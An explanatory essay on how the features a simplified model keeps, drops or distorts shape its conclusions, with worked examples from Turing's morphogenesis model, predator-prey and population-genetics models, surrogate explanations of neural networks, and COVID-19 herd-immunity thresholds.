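# How the choice of features in a simplified model shapes its conclusions

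## What a simplified model keeps and leaves out

A simplified model is a description of a complex system, or a physical stand-in for one, that keeps some of the system's features and drops or distorts the rest. In *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (1952), the mathematician Alan Turing called his model of a growing embryo "a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification". He hoped he had kept the features that mattered most, given what biologists then knew.

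Turing wanted to show how a uniform tissue could acquire a pattern under ordinary physical laws. He pictured cells in which a few chemicals react with one another and leak into neighbouring cells. His smallest example has two cells and two chemicals, X and Y. In each cell the reactions produce X at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1 and Y at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1. For each unit of difference in concentration between the cells, X leaks across at the rate 0.5 and Y at the rate 4.5. If every concentration equals 1, nothing changes. Turing then changed the first cell to X = 1.06 and Y = 1.02, and the second to X = 0.94 and Y = 0.98. In the first cell the reactions now add X at the rate 0.18 while leakage removes it at 0.06, so X rises at 0.12. The same calculation shows Y rising at 0.04. Each rate is twice that chemical's initial distance from 1, so the difference between the cells grows exponentially, and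 after about 1.4 units of time the second cell has no X left.

Without the leakage, and with everything else unchanged, X in the first cell rises from 1.06 to about 1.11, then falls back, and both cells return to 1 without forming a pattern. Leakage normally evens out differences, so a modeller could easily have left it out as a detail that only works against patterns, and would then have concluded that these reactions cannot produce one.

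Turing ignored the electrical properties and internal structure of cells, and he considered only tissue that was not growing. He even left out genes, reasoning that they act by setting reaction rates, so a modeller who has the rates does not need the genes. He added that this holds as long as nobody is comparing one organism with another. A model of why two species differ could not leave genes out. Despite these simplifications, Turing's paper had a substantial impact on both biology and chemistry, according to Ball (2015) in *Forging patterns and making waves from biology to geology*.

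### The basic terms

A model's target system is the part of the world that the modeller wants to learn about. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, engineers put a small wooden car into a wind tunnel to learn about the full-sized car, which is the target. A feature is any property of the target that a model may keep or drop, such as the car's shape, material or weight. The wooden car copies the shape but not the material, so engineers can use it to study airflow but not a crash. Modellers must also be careful when they draw conclusions from a feature they have copied. For example, a ship's water resistance is not a hundred times that of its 1:100 model, because resistance does not grow in simple proportion to size.

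Abstraction means leaving a feature out without saying anything false about it. A street map that omits the heights of buildings is an abstraction, and everything it shows can still be accurate. Idealisation means deliberately describing a feature falsely, as when a physicist treats ice as frictionless to work out how a skater glides. The distinction follows Godfrey-Smith's *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology* (2006). According to Stuart and Kozlov's *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing* (2024), this way of thinking still dominates the philosophy of science, though it has rivals.

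Most models abstract from some features and idealise others. Godfrey-Smith's example is the simplest kind of model in population genetics, which describes a population by a single location in the genome. That is an abstraction, but these models also assume that the population is infinitely large, which is an idealisation. Turing similarly abstracted from the electrical properties of his cells by leaving them out, and idealised the cells by treating them as points.

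It is harder to omit a feature without describing it falsely in mathematics than in words. A writer can simply not mention friction, but Godfrey-Smith observes that leaving it out of an equation of motion usually amounts to setting it to zero, which is false. So a modeller may sincerely report having "left out" a feature when the equations in fact represent it as absent. Godfrey-Smith also warns that when a simplified description works well, its users may wrongly infer that the target contains nothing beyond what the description mentions.

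An approximation is an inexact description of the target that is close enough for some purpose, such as "The pendulum of that clock takes about two seconds to swing." Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, works through the case of a body falling from rest against weak resistance. Its exact speed after time t is (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the resistance. For small t this is nearly gt. If g is 9.8 metres per second squared and k is 0.1 per second, the exact speed after one second is 9.33 metres per second and the approximation gives 9.8, about 5% too high. After ten seconds the figures are 62 and 98. How good the approximation is therefore depends on how long the body has been falling.

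Norton reserves "idealisation" for something slightly different, a second system that stands in for the target (here, a body falling in a vacuum). His usage highlights that whether a stand-in is suitable depends on its purpose. For example, a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block in a study of how blocks stack, but not in a study of how they float.

### Choosing features to explain, and choosing them to predict

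Feature selection in statistics is a different task from choosing the features of a simplified model. Statisticians start with a table that may have tens of thousands of columns and look for a smaller set that works well for prediction. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) lists three objectives: better predictions, predictors that are faster and need fewer resources, and a better understanding of the process behind the data. The third overlaps with the modeller's aim, but a feature can help with the first two without improving understanding.

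A barometer reading predicts rain, so a routine that selects features for accuracy is right to keep it. But pushing the needle down does not bring rain, because the reading and the rain both depend on air pressure. The reading is a proxy feature, meaning that it predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with something that helps to produce the outcome. A forecaster can rely on proxies for as long as the correlation lasts, but someone who wants to know what would happen if a feature changed cannot. Besides choosing which features to keep, as a statistician does, a modeller chooses how finely to describe each feature and whether to describe it falsely.

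### When the target is a neural network

People now use simplified models to study some machine learning systems. The most common kind of system is a neural network, a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a set of numbers, such as an applicant's income and debts or a piece of text in numerical form. The calculation runs through layers, each made of many small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule, often replacing a negative total with zero. The number it passes on is called its activation. The last layer gives the output, such as a credit score or a probability for each possible next word.

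A toy network that scores loan applicants shows the arithmetic. Its inputs are income and debt, in tens of thousands. The first unit has weights of 1 and −2, the second has weights of −1 and 3, and each unit replaces a negative total with zero. The score is the first unit's output divided by two, minus the second unit's output. An applicant with income 4 and debt 1 gives totals of 2 and −1, so the second unit outputs zero and the score is 1. If the debt rises to 3, the first unit outputs zero, the second outputs 5, and the score is −5.

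Engineers train the weights of a real network instead of picking them by hand. They start from random values and run the network on training data, a large collection of examples with known answers. A procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and they repeat this many times. The trained network may perform very well, but no one has written down how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers have every weight and understand each unit, yet do not understand the system. The variables that matter in the computation are generally not single units, so researchers have to search for them, using recent tools such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

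A simpler model is one way around this. It may be a surrogate model, such as a ten-line decision tree fitted to imitate the network's outputs, or a simplified account of the computation inside the network. People need such models for practical as well as scientific reasons. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the program's actual reasoning.

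The network that a surrogate imitates is itself a model fitted to data about the world, so a surrogate can match the network and still be a poor guide to the world. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple surrogates to networks that predict numerical quantities. Several agreed closely with their network but predicted the real quantity less well than a plain linear model trained directly on the data. Explaining why a network gave an answer and explaining why that answer is true therefore require separate evidence.

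Unlike an epidemiologist, who cannot rerun an epidemic with one contact removed, a researcher who has a network's weights can rerun the same input as often as she likes. She can also record every activation exactly and set any internal value to a number she chooses, which is called an intervention. Researchers without the weights have much less to work with. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) points out that the companies behind most widely deployed language models reveal, at best, the probabilities of some output words.

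### The same answer by different steps

Two programs can sort the list 2, 3, 1. One finds the smallest number not yet in place and swaps it into place, so the list becomes 1, 3, 2 and then 1, 2, 3. The other goes through the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, which gives 2, 1, 3 and then 1, 2, 3. Both programs produce the same final result for every list. But if a power cut stopped the first program after one swap, someone who used the second program to predict the list it left would get it wrong.

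Fidelity is how closely a simplified model's outputs agree with those of its target. Faithfulness is whether the model reaches its outputs by the same mechanism. As a model of the first sorting program, the second has perfect fidelity and poor faithfulness. Olah (2025) also uses sorting, in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, to explain why imitations of a network's parts may work differently from the parts they replace. But he adds that if two sorting programs had to hold the same list in memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same program, which gives researchers something to measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly define an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer.

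The literature does not consistently distinguish fidelity from faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement of outputs "behavioural faithfulness", and the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists "output faithfulness" as a measure of fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg do distinguish the terms, but they found that many evaluations assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which removes the distinction. The sorting programs are a counterexample to this assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish both terms from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in the judge's case.

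Chlenski and colleagues gave eleven language models the same yes-or-no questions about short passages and measured how strongly each model leaned towards yes or no. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how much the leaning changed. For each pair of models they computed r², which is 1 when the two models' figures have an exact linear relationship and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The median was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of the deletions, so models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences.

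Part of that gap comes from pooling all the questions, since two models that are usually right will agree on the answers simply because they are right. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, r² on the answers was 0.66 overall, but 0.42 and 0.35 among questions with the same correct answer. The gap narrowed in the same way across the models, and it reversed on questions that both models got right. Chlenski and colleagues note that the deletions show which inputs have an effect but do not establish a full mechanism.

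Faithfulness is harder to establish than fidelity, partly because researchers have not agreed on what would count as success. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers who study the insides of networks do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Existing tests of faithfulness can also rank the same two explanations differently, a problem that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so some input will always expose a difference. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of degree, so that an explanation can be judged faithful enough for a particular task and set of inputs.

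### The order of work

The modeller has to settle the question first, because the features that can safely be left out depend on it. Turing could discard the genes only after settling that he was not comparing organisms. Next the modeller chooses which features to keep, which to leave out and which to describe falsely, and then measures how closely the model's outputs match the target's. A good match on familiar cases does not establish that the model shares the target's mechanism, so the modeller next tests the model on kinds of input it was not fitted to, and changes the target from inside to check whether the model predicts the effect. After that the modeller changes the choice of features, fits the model again, and sees which results still hold. The modeller draws conclusions last, and they should go no further than the features and tests support.

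## Deciding what may be left out

Suppose a biologist wants to model a lake where pike eat roach. Let x be the number of roach in thousands and y the number of pike in hundreds. In a classic model named after the mathematician Vito Volterra, the roach change at the rate x − 0.1xy and the pike at the rate 0.02xy − 0.5y. The roach breed steadily and pike eat some of them, while the pike multiply by eating roach and otherwise die off. Real roach also compete with one another for food. The biologist can include this competition by replacing the first x in the roach's rate with x(1 − x/100), so that the roach would stop increasing at 100,000 even without pike.

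Whether she can leave crowding out depends on what she wants to know. The lake's long-run average is 25,000 roach with or without crowding, so the simpler model is good enough for that number. For pike, leaving crowding out gives a long-run average of 1,000 instead of 750, which is a third too high. The simpler model is also wrong about whether the cycle lasts. Without crowding, both populations rise and fall forever unless they start exactly in balance, but with crowding the swings shrink until both populations settle.

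Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, describes how the pioneers of population genetics treated the environment as constant, although they knew it was not. They were asking whether weak natural selection could account for evolutionary change. Suppose carriers of a gene variant leave 1% more offspring than non-carriers. In the simplest model, the variant spreads from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations. If the advantage is only 0.1%, the spread takes about 9,200 generations. If a changing environment makes the advantage alternate between the two values, it takes about 1,700. Weak selection transforms the population in every case, so including a varying environment would have complicated the mathematics without changing the answer. By 1966 biologists were asking how species adapt to varying environments, and a model built for that question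 has to include the variation.

### Generality, realism and precision

Levins also explained why modellers do not include everything. A full model of several species evolving together might need a hundred simultaneous equations. Some of the quantities would each take a lifetime to measure, the computers of the time could not solve the equations, and the solution would mean nothing to a human reader. Computers are much faster now, but they still cannot supply the missing measurements or make the solution intelligible.

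Modellers want a model to be general (it applies to many systems), realistic (it describes their features correctly) and precise (it gives exact predictions). Levins argued that no manageable model can maximise all three, and he described strategies that each sacrifice one. Many fishery biologists sacrifice generality. They model one population in detail to predict its numbers over a short period, and their model may be useless elsewhere. Physicists who move into population biology tend to sacrifice realism. They use equations like Volterra's, which cover many predators and prey and give exact results, and they hope that the errors from omitted features will be small or cancel out. In the lake, that hope comes true for the roach but not for the pike. Levins himself preferred to sacrifice precision. He often specified only that one quantity rises or falls with another, so he could predict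 how island and mainland species would compare, for example, but not exact values.

Levins did not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that modellers cannot always vary these properties independently, which would rule out a strict trade-off between them. But Levins's argument is partly about human limits, since he attributes the need for many models partly to "a mind that can only cope with few variables at a time". *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, a later work on a related trade-off, likewise concludes from three case studies that there is no strict theoretical limit and that the best balance depends heavily on context.

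Besides dropping features, a modeller can merge several into one. Levins found that variation over time, patchy habitat and low productivity can all affect a species by making its environment more uncertain, so he could replace them with a single quantity, uncertainty. Nobody can then tell from the uncertainty which features caused it, so a conservationist deciding whether to join up patches of habitat or provide food would need the separate features.

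### Weisberg's three kinds of idealisation

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), the philosopher Michael Weisberg sorted modellers' reasons for accepting a false assumption into types. In one type, Galilean idealisation, the modeller distorts a feature because the full problem is too hard. The biologist might leave out crowding because she cannot yet solve the equations that include it. Her justification is temporary, since she expects to put crowding back when methods improve.

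In minimalist idealisation, the modeller explains a phenomenon by keeping only its core causes. Weisberg's example is Boyle's law, under which halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. When explaining the law, physicists often assume that gas molecules never collide with one another. Molecules do collide, but a low-pressure gas behaves as if they did not. The assumption is a way of stating that collisions are irrelevant, so physicists would have no reason to include them even with better computers.

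In multiple-models idealisation, the modeller builds several models with different assumptions because no single model serves every purpose. The biologist might use Volterra's equations to teach students why predators and prey can cycle, and a detailed model of the lake to set a fishing quota. The trade-off that Levins described justifies this approach. In *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006), Weisberg interprets Levins's paper as mainly a defence of using multiple idealised models. Levins also valued having several models because a result they share is less likely to come from the simplifications in any one of them.

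A term missing from an equation can belong to any of these kinds, depending on why the modeller left it out. The reason affects how she should react to later results. If adding crowding to the model changes the predicted number of pike, that is progress for a modeller who omitted crowding for convenience, but it shows that one who omitted it as irrelevant was wrong.

Walmsley, in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, argues that the minimalist kind of idealization in Weisberg's classification is too minimal. He also argues that Weisberg's account of multiple models misdescribes ensemble modelling, in which scientists run several models of one system and compare or combine the results.

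### Which features make a difference

A minimalist needs a way to tell which causes are the core ones. In 2009 the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed testing a factor by removing it from a correct causal account that entails the event. If the account no longer entails the event, the factor is a difference-maker and belongs in the explanation. Otherwise, the explanation should leave it out. Suppose a bridge that can bear 10 tonnes collapses under a 14-tonne lorry. The lorry's weight is a difference-maker because the collapse does not follow without it. The collapse still follows without the radio playing in the cab, so the explanation should leave out the radio.

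The result of this test also depends on the question. The driver's five-minute stop for coffee made no difference to whether the bridge fell, but it does make a difference if an investigator asks why the bridge fell at 9.05 and not at 9.00.

Strevens allows false statements in an explanation, but only about factors that make no difference. On his account, those statements show which factors are irrelevant, and the true part of the model provides the explanation. Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober had proposed a similar test in 2002, by which an idealisation is harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted value. By that test, leaving out crowding is harmless when predicting the average number of roach but harmful when predicting the number of pike. Collin Rice, in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (2018), calls this general approach the standard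 view of how to justify idealisations.

Angela Potochnik's rule is looser than Strevens's. She lets a researcher neglect a factor that affects the outcome if it is unimportant to the causal pattern the researcher is studying. An ecologist studying predation may ignore a parasite that kills one roach in a hundred, while a colleague studying parasites may not. But Potochnik still requires an explanation to account for every factor that significantly influences the probability of the event. Her rule fits scientific practice better, since few models include every factor that affects the outcome. It is also easier to abuse, because a researcher can always describe an inconvenient factor as unimportant to her interests.

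### Rice's objection

Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, argues that rules like these depend on three assumptions:

- The target system decomposes, so that scientists can separate what the relevant features contribute from what the irrelevant ones contribute.
- The model decomposes, so that scientists can separate what its accurate parts contribute from what its inaccurate parts contribute.
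- The accurate parts of the model map onto the relevant features of the target, and the inaccurate parts distort only irrelevant ones.

Rice says that nobody has given a clear argument for the assumption about the target, and that a theory of models should avoid depending on claims about how the world is built. He does not try to refute the assumption, and concentrates on the model and the mapping instead.

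Rice's main example against decomposing the model is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas through a constant R. The law rests on assumptions that include molecules with no volume, no forces between molecules, statistically independent velocities and Newtonian mechanics. Rice thinks no one could say which accurate part of the law would remain without these assumptions, because the statistical mathematics behind the law needs them. He considers an ideal gas a fundamentally different kind of system from a real one, and thinks physicists cannot get from a real gas to an ideal one by removing details.

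Rice uses the Hardy-Weinberg model of heredity to argue against the mapping assumption. If a gene has two variants, A1 and A2, with shares p and q in the population, the model predicts that p² of the next generation will carry two copies of A1, 2pq one of each, and q² two copies of A2. If p is 0.7, these groups make up 49%, 42% and 9% of the next generation and of every later one. Biologists derive this by assuming an infinitely large population that mates at random, with no mutation, selection or migration.

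In a real population, chance affects which copies of a gene parents pass on. Among 50 individuals, who carry 100 copies, chance typically shifts the share of A1 by about 4.6 percentage points in one generation. Over many generations this process, called drift, can eliminate a variant. Biologists who assume an infinite population leave out an effect that occurs in every real one. They cannot correct the assumption without losing the result that the shares stay exactly constant.

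A defender of Strevens could reply that drift makes a difference to some outcomes but not others. In a population of 500,000, chance typically shifts the share of A1 by only about 0.05 percentage points in a generation. Assuming an infinite population therefore seems harmless when explaining why the genotype shares in the next generation are close to 49%, 42% and 9%. This reply works for large populations over short periods, but it does not help a biologist who uses the model to explain the history of a small population.

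Rice argues that looser rules like Potochnik's do not solve the problem, because some models distort even the causes that matter most. He gives the example of phase transitions, such as boiling, which physicists explain by treating the substance as if it had infinitely many particles, because in the mathematics only an infinite system changes abruptly from one phase to another. Rice concludes that the explanation distorts the process that produces the transition. But Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, cite work indicating that a large but finite number of particles is enough to account for the phenomena, in which case the assumption of infinity is unnecessary.

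### Explaining without accurate parts

Anyone who uses a model that distorts the causes has to say why it explains anything. Robert Batterman and Rice gave an answer in 2014 based on universality classes, which are groups of systems that behave alike on a large scale although their parts differ. In one of Rice's examples, point particles move along a hexagonal grid in one of six directions. When particles meet and their momenta cancel, each turns through 60 degrees. No real fluid is made like this, but a computer simulation of many such particles can reproduce many of the large-scale behaviours of real fluids.

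According to Rice, scientists can use such a model to learn how an outcome depends on certain features, for example how the pressure of a gas depends on its temperature. The dependence may hold in the model for quite different reasons than it does in the target. The model would then have high fidelity but poor faithfulness, like the second sorting program in the earlier example, and Rice would still count it as explanatory.

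Marc Lange (2015) and Alexander Reutlinger (2017) question whether such explanations can do without common features, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The grid model gives their doubt some support. Two particles that meet head-on leave in opposite directions, so the collision conserves momentum, as collisions in a real fluid do. Without that shared feature, the particles would diffuse and not flow like a fluid. The model arguably still contains an accurate difference-maker, but a more abstract one than the shape or movement of individual molecules.

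A modeller who relies on universality also needs evidence that the target belongs to the same class as the model. Rice allows her to rely on the observed similarity between them, even if nobody has explained it. That is reasonable for behaviour she has already compared, but it gives her little reason to trust the model under new conditions. Physicists have stronger evidence for some fluids and magnets. They use renormalisation, which repeatedly redescribes a system at larger scales, to work out which details stop mattering.

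### Putting features back

De-idealisation means correcting a false assumption, or restoring a missing feature, to check whether the conclusion still holds. The idea is usually traced to Ernan McMullin's work in 1985. In 2004 the philosopher John Earman gave a strict version of the principle behind it, that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when scientists remove the idealisations.

To apply the check to the lake, suppose there is food for 1 million roach instead of 100,000. The average number of pike is then 975, and with food for 10 million roach it is about 998. The simple model's figure of 1,000 is therefore a good approximation for a lake with plenty of food. But the swings die out however much food there is, and more food only makes them last longer. The simple model produces an endless cycle only because it leaves out crowding completely, and a biologist who checked only the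 averages would miss this.

Critics object that de-idealisation is too demanding if it means returning to a complete description of the target, which nobody has. In *Deidealization* (2019), Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan reject the view that scientists can simply reverse the modelling process, and argue that de-idealising is a creative part of modelling. Potochnik adds that scientists often don't want to remove their idealisations.

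Luo and Chua agree that complete de-idealisation cannot be achieved, but they think a weaker check is still worth making. On their account, a modeller needs to show that the idealised model is close enough, in the respects that matter for the purpose, to something more realistic, which may itself be idealised.

Sometimes the modeller can make this comparison by changing a few numbers in an equation. The van der Waals equation, (P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT, corrects the ideal gas law for the attraction between molecules (a) and the space they take up (b). For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 25 litres, the ideal gas law gives a pressure only 0.4% higher than the corrected equation. In half a litre, it gives 50 bar, compared with 40 bar from the corrected equation. Physicists can therefore see roughly where the simpler law is safe to use.

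Rice asks what the gas law would look like without its idealisations. In this example, physicists can correct two of the assumptions separately, so the law's assumptions are easier to separate than he suggests. Others remain, such as Newtonian mechanics, and Luo and Chua accept that some models have assumptions too entangled to correct one at a time.

When no such adjustment is available, Luo and Chua look for the same feature in a different kind of model. Early models of black holes, for example, assumed perfect symmetry and contained singularities, where the theory breaks down. Many physicists suspected that the symmetry produced the singularities, but Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later showed that singularities arise under much more general conditions that don't require it. Luo and Chua also accept comparisons with a different phenomenon if the likeness is physical as well as mathematical.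 For instance, physicists can support the claim that gravitational waves carry energy by comparing them with the better-understood electromagnetic waves.

Luo and Chua's last method compares the model with measurements over time. The Ising model represents a material as a grid of units that each take one of two states. In the 1960s physicists used it to predict a number that describes how a gas behaves near the point where gas and liquid become indistinguishable. The Ising model gave 5.2, older models gave 3, and experiments suggested about 4.2. The Ising model was only slightly closer, off by 1.0 compared with 1.2 for the older models. Luo and Chua put more weight on later refinements to the model and the experiments, which brought the figures closer together. By contrast, Niels Bohr's model of the atom matched hydrogen well at first, but repeated refinements failed to remove discrepancies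 elsewhere, which was a major reason physicists abandoned it.

Of these checks, agreement with measurements gives the weakest evidence about mechanism, and McMullin was suspicious of models that merely fit the data. Luo and Chua reply that a model which keeps improving across many kinds of measurement deserves some trust, though they grant that a stricter definition of de-idealisation might exclude this method.

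### Questions to answer before choosing features

A modeller who chooses features after seeing the results can usually find a reason to call an awkward one irrelevant. It is harder to do this if she has already answered these questions in writing:

- What outcome should the model explain or predict? "How many pike will there be on average?" and "Will the numbers keep cycling?" need different models of the same lake.
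- Under what conditions must the answer hold, and for how long? The infinite population in the Hardy-Weinberg model is far safer for one generation of 500,000 than for a hundred generations of 50.
- How large an error would change the decision that depends on the answer?
- Which matters least here: generality, realism or precision?
- Has each missing feature really gone unmentioned, or do the equations set it to zero?
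- Why is each feature missing or distorted? It may be too hard to include, it may make no difference, or another model may cover it.
- If the claim is that a feature makes no difference, what is the evidence, and what result would show that the claim is wrong?
- Which more realistic model, or which measurements, will serve as the check?

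## How one omitted feature changes an epidemic forecast

In the spring of 2020, governments wanted to know what share of people would have to become immune to the new coronavirus before the epidemic would shrink without restrictions. Epidemiologists call this share the herd-immunity threshold. Fox, Potu and colleagues (2020) noted in *The COVID-19 herd immunity threshold is not low* that estimates for COVID-19 ranged from 6% to over 60%. Much of the disagreement was about one feature, how much people differ in their chances of catching the virus and passing it on.

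### A population in which everyone is alike

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects at the start of an outbreak, when nobody is immune. In the simplest model, everyone has the same number of contacts, meets other people at random and is equally easy to infect. When a share S of the population is still susceptible, an infected person infects R0 × S others on average, because the other contacts are already immune. The epidemic grows while this number is above 1. It falls to 1 when S = 1/R0, so the epidemic starts to shrink once more than 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune. If R0 is 2.5, this threshold is 60%.

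*Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* (2020) points out that an epidemic continues after it reaches the herd immunity threshold. At that point each infected person still infects one other on average, and many people may be infected. In the simplest model, an unrestricted epidemic with an R0 of 2.5 eventually infects about 89% of the population.

### Adding unequal contact

The next example uses invented numbers. It keeps R0 at 2.5 and adds one feature, variation in contact rates. Half the people have a contact rate of 1 and half have a rate of 3. Someone with the higher rate is three times as likely to catch the virus and, once infected, passes it on to three times as many people.

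A high-contact person therefore contributes 3 × 3 = 9 times as much to the spread as a low-contact person. The groups are the same size, so at the start the low-contact group accounts for one tenth of the spread and the high-contact group for nine tenths. If x and y are the shares of the low-contact and high-contact groups that are still susceptible, each infected person now infects 2.5 × (x + 9y)/10 others on average.

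If a low-contact person has a chance x of having escaped infection so far, a high-contact person has faced the same risk three times over, so their chance is y = x³. The epidemic stops growing when (x + 9x³)/10 = 0.4, which gives x ≈ 0.715 and x³ ≈ 0.365. At that point, about 28.5% of the low-contact group and 63.5% of the high-contact group have caught the virus, or 46% of the whole population.

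The threshold falls from 60% to 46% because the virus reaches the most active people early and their immunity blocks the most transmission. If the same number of immune people were spread evenly across the two groups, each infected person would still infect 2.5 × 0.54 = 1.35 others and the epidemic would keep growing. *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection* (Montalbán, Corder and Gomes, 2022) derives thresholds for a continuous range of contact rates, under the same assumption that catching and passing on the virus both scale with a person's contact rate.

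Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020) built a fuller version in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*. They divided people into six age groups, with contact rates based on a survey. Within each age group, half the people had a normal level of social activity, a quarter had half that level and a quarter had twice that level. For each version of the model, they ran an epidemic under restrictions that cut all contacts by the same proportion, then lifted the restrictions. The threshold was the share of people infected under the strictest restrictions that could be lifted without a second epidemic.

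| Differences included | R0 = 2.0 | R0 = 2.5 | R0 = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Age | 46.0% | 55.8% | 62.5% |
| Activity | 37.7% | 46.3% | 52.5% |
| Age and activity | 34.6% | 43.0% | 49.1% |

Activity matters more than age here, so a model that includes only age misses most of the effect. At the 43% threshold, 78% of highly active teenagers have caught the virus, compared with 15% of the least active people over 60. Britton and colleagues also simulated restrictions lasting from mid-March to the end of June. The most severe ones led to a second wave and to more infections overall than moderate ones, because the first wave was further from over when the restrictions ended.

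Britton and colleagues called the 43% figure an illustration, not a best estimate, because they had chosen the activity levels arbitrarily. They expected that including most other differences between people, such as household size, would lower the threshold. But they did not know what would happen if people's activity levels changed over time.

### How unequal people are

The size of the reduction depends on how much people vary. A common measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is 0.5 in the two-group example and almost the same for Britton's activity levels, so both give a threshold of about 46%.

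Gomes, Corder and colleagues (2020) had already argued, in *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2*, that models which limit this variation overestimate both the herd immunity threshold and the size of epidemics. That summer, many of the same researchers estimated thresholds for Belgium, England, Portugal and Spain in *Herd immunity thresholds for SARS-CoV-2 estimated from unfolding epidemics* (Aguas, Corder and colleagues). They looked for the amount of variation that best reproduced the rise and fall in daily cases, rather than measuring contacts directly. Their coefficients of variation ranged from 1.6 to 4.3, and their thresholds from 6% in Portugal to 21% in England.

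If people differ only in susceptibility, the herd immunity threshold for the distribution Aguas and colleagues used is 1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1 + CV²)), where CV is the coefficient of variation. They estimated an R0 of 2.9 and a CV of 1.9 for England, which gives a threshold of just over 20%, whereas the simple formula gives 66%. If people differ in their contacts instead, 2CV² replaces CV² in the formula. They fitted this version too and obtained similar thresholds.

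Surveys of contacts between age groups imply much less variation, with coefficients between 0.3 and 0.5. Aguas and colleagues replied that averaging within age groups hides differences between individuals, and that contact surveys ignore biological differences in susceptibility. Both points are reasonable, but they do not show that the true coefficient is as high as 2 or 4.

Cases also fall when people avoid one another, so a model fitted to the fall has to separate the effect of immunity from that of caution. Aguas and colleagues assumed that the effect of restrictions built up over 21 days, held for 30 and then faded over 120. If people stayed cautious for longer, the model could overestimate the effect of immunity. They tried fade-out periods of 150 and 180 days and found little change. However, when they later fitted similar models to deaths in England and Scotland up to July 2020, the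 estimated herd immunity threshold was about 15% if they assumed that contacts returned to normal over 120 days, and about 34% if they assumed that contacts had not begun to return. With data up to February 2021, the estimates were 25–29%.

Case counts alone may not be enough to determine how varying susceptibility affects an epidemic. Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023), in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*, describe this effect as almost impossible to measure and show that, in a model, it is equivalent to having part of the population immune from the start.

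Comparing countries gives some independent evidence that immunity was not the main reason the first waves ended. Researchers at Imperial College London observed that total deaths per head had levelled off at very different levels in Germany, the Netherlands and Italy (NIHR Imperial BRC, *Declines in COVID-19 cases not due to herd immunity*, 2020). If herd immunity had ended the waves, these levels should have been broadly similar. Countries that locked down early also had fewer deaths in the following weeks, which suggests that restrictions explain much of the difference. This evidence is not decisive, because herd immunity thresholds can vary between countries.

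### When contact rates change

The models so far give each person a fixed place in the ranking from least to most active, but real people's places change over time. A student who goes to parties in March may spend June revising at home, while someone who stayed in all spring may go out often in the summer.

In the two-group example, suppose the epidemic has just reached its 46% threshold, and everyone then draws a new contact rate at random. Half the population still has a rate of 1 and half a rate of 3, and nobody has lost immunity. But the immune people are now spread evenly across the groups. Each infected person therefore infects 1.35 others instead of 1, and the epidemic can start growing again.

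Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2021) developed this idea in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*. They replaced R0 × S with R0 × S^λ, where λ, the "immunity factor", measures how strongly past infections slow the spread. In the simplest model λ is 1. They estimated λ at about 4.5 for New York City from first-wave data on hospital patients and deaths, and at about 4 after allowing for changes in people's movements. But they put the long-term value at about 2, because much of the variation in people's activity is short-lived.

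Tkachenko and colleagues estimated that 30% of New Yorkers had caught the virus by early June 2020. The effect of that immunity depends on λ, which measures how strongly past infections reduce transmission. With an R0 of 2.5, chosen here for illustration, each infected person infects an average of 0.6 others when λ is 4, but about 1.2 when λ falls to 2. The share of people who must have been infected for the epidemic to shrink rises from 20% to 37%. New York could therefore have had enough immunity to end its first wave but not enough to prevent another. They call this temporary state "transient collective immunity".

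This suggests another way to interpret the low thresholds. Aguas and colleagues' estimates for England, which include variation in susceptibility, correspond to a λ of 4.6, close to the first-wave value in New York. Someone using a model with fixed differences would take that value as permanent and conclude that the epidemic was nearly over.

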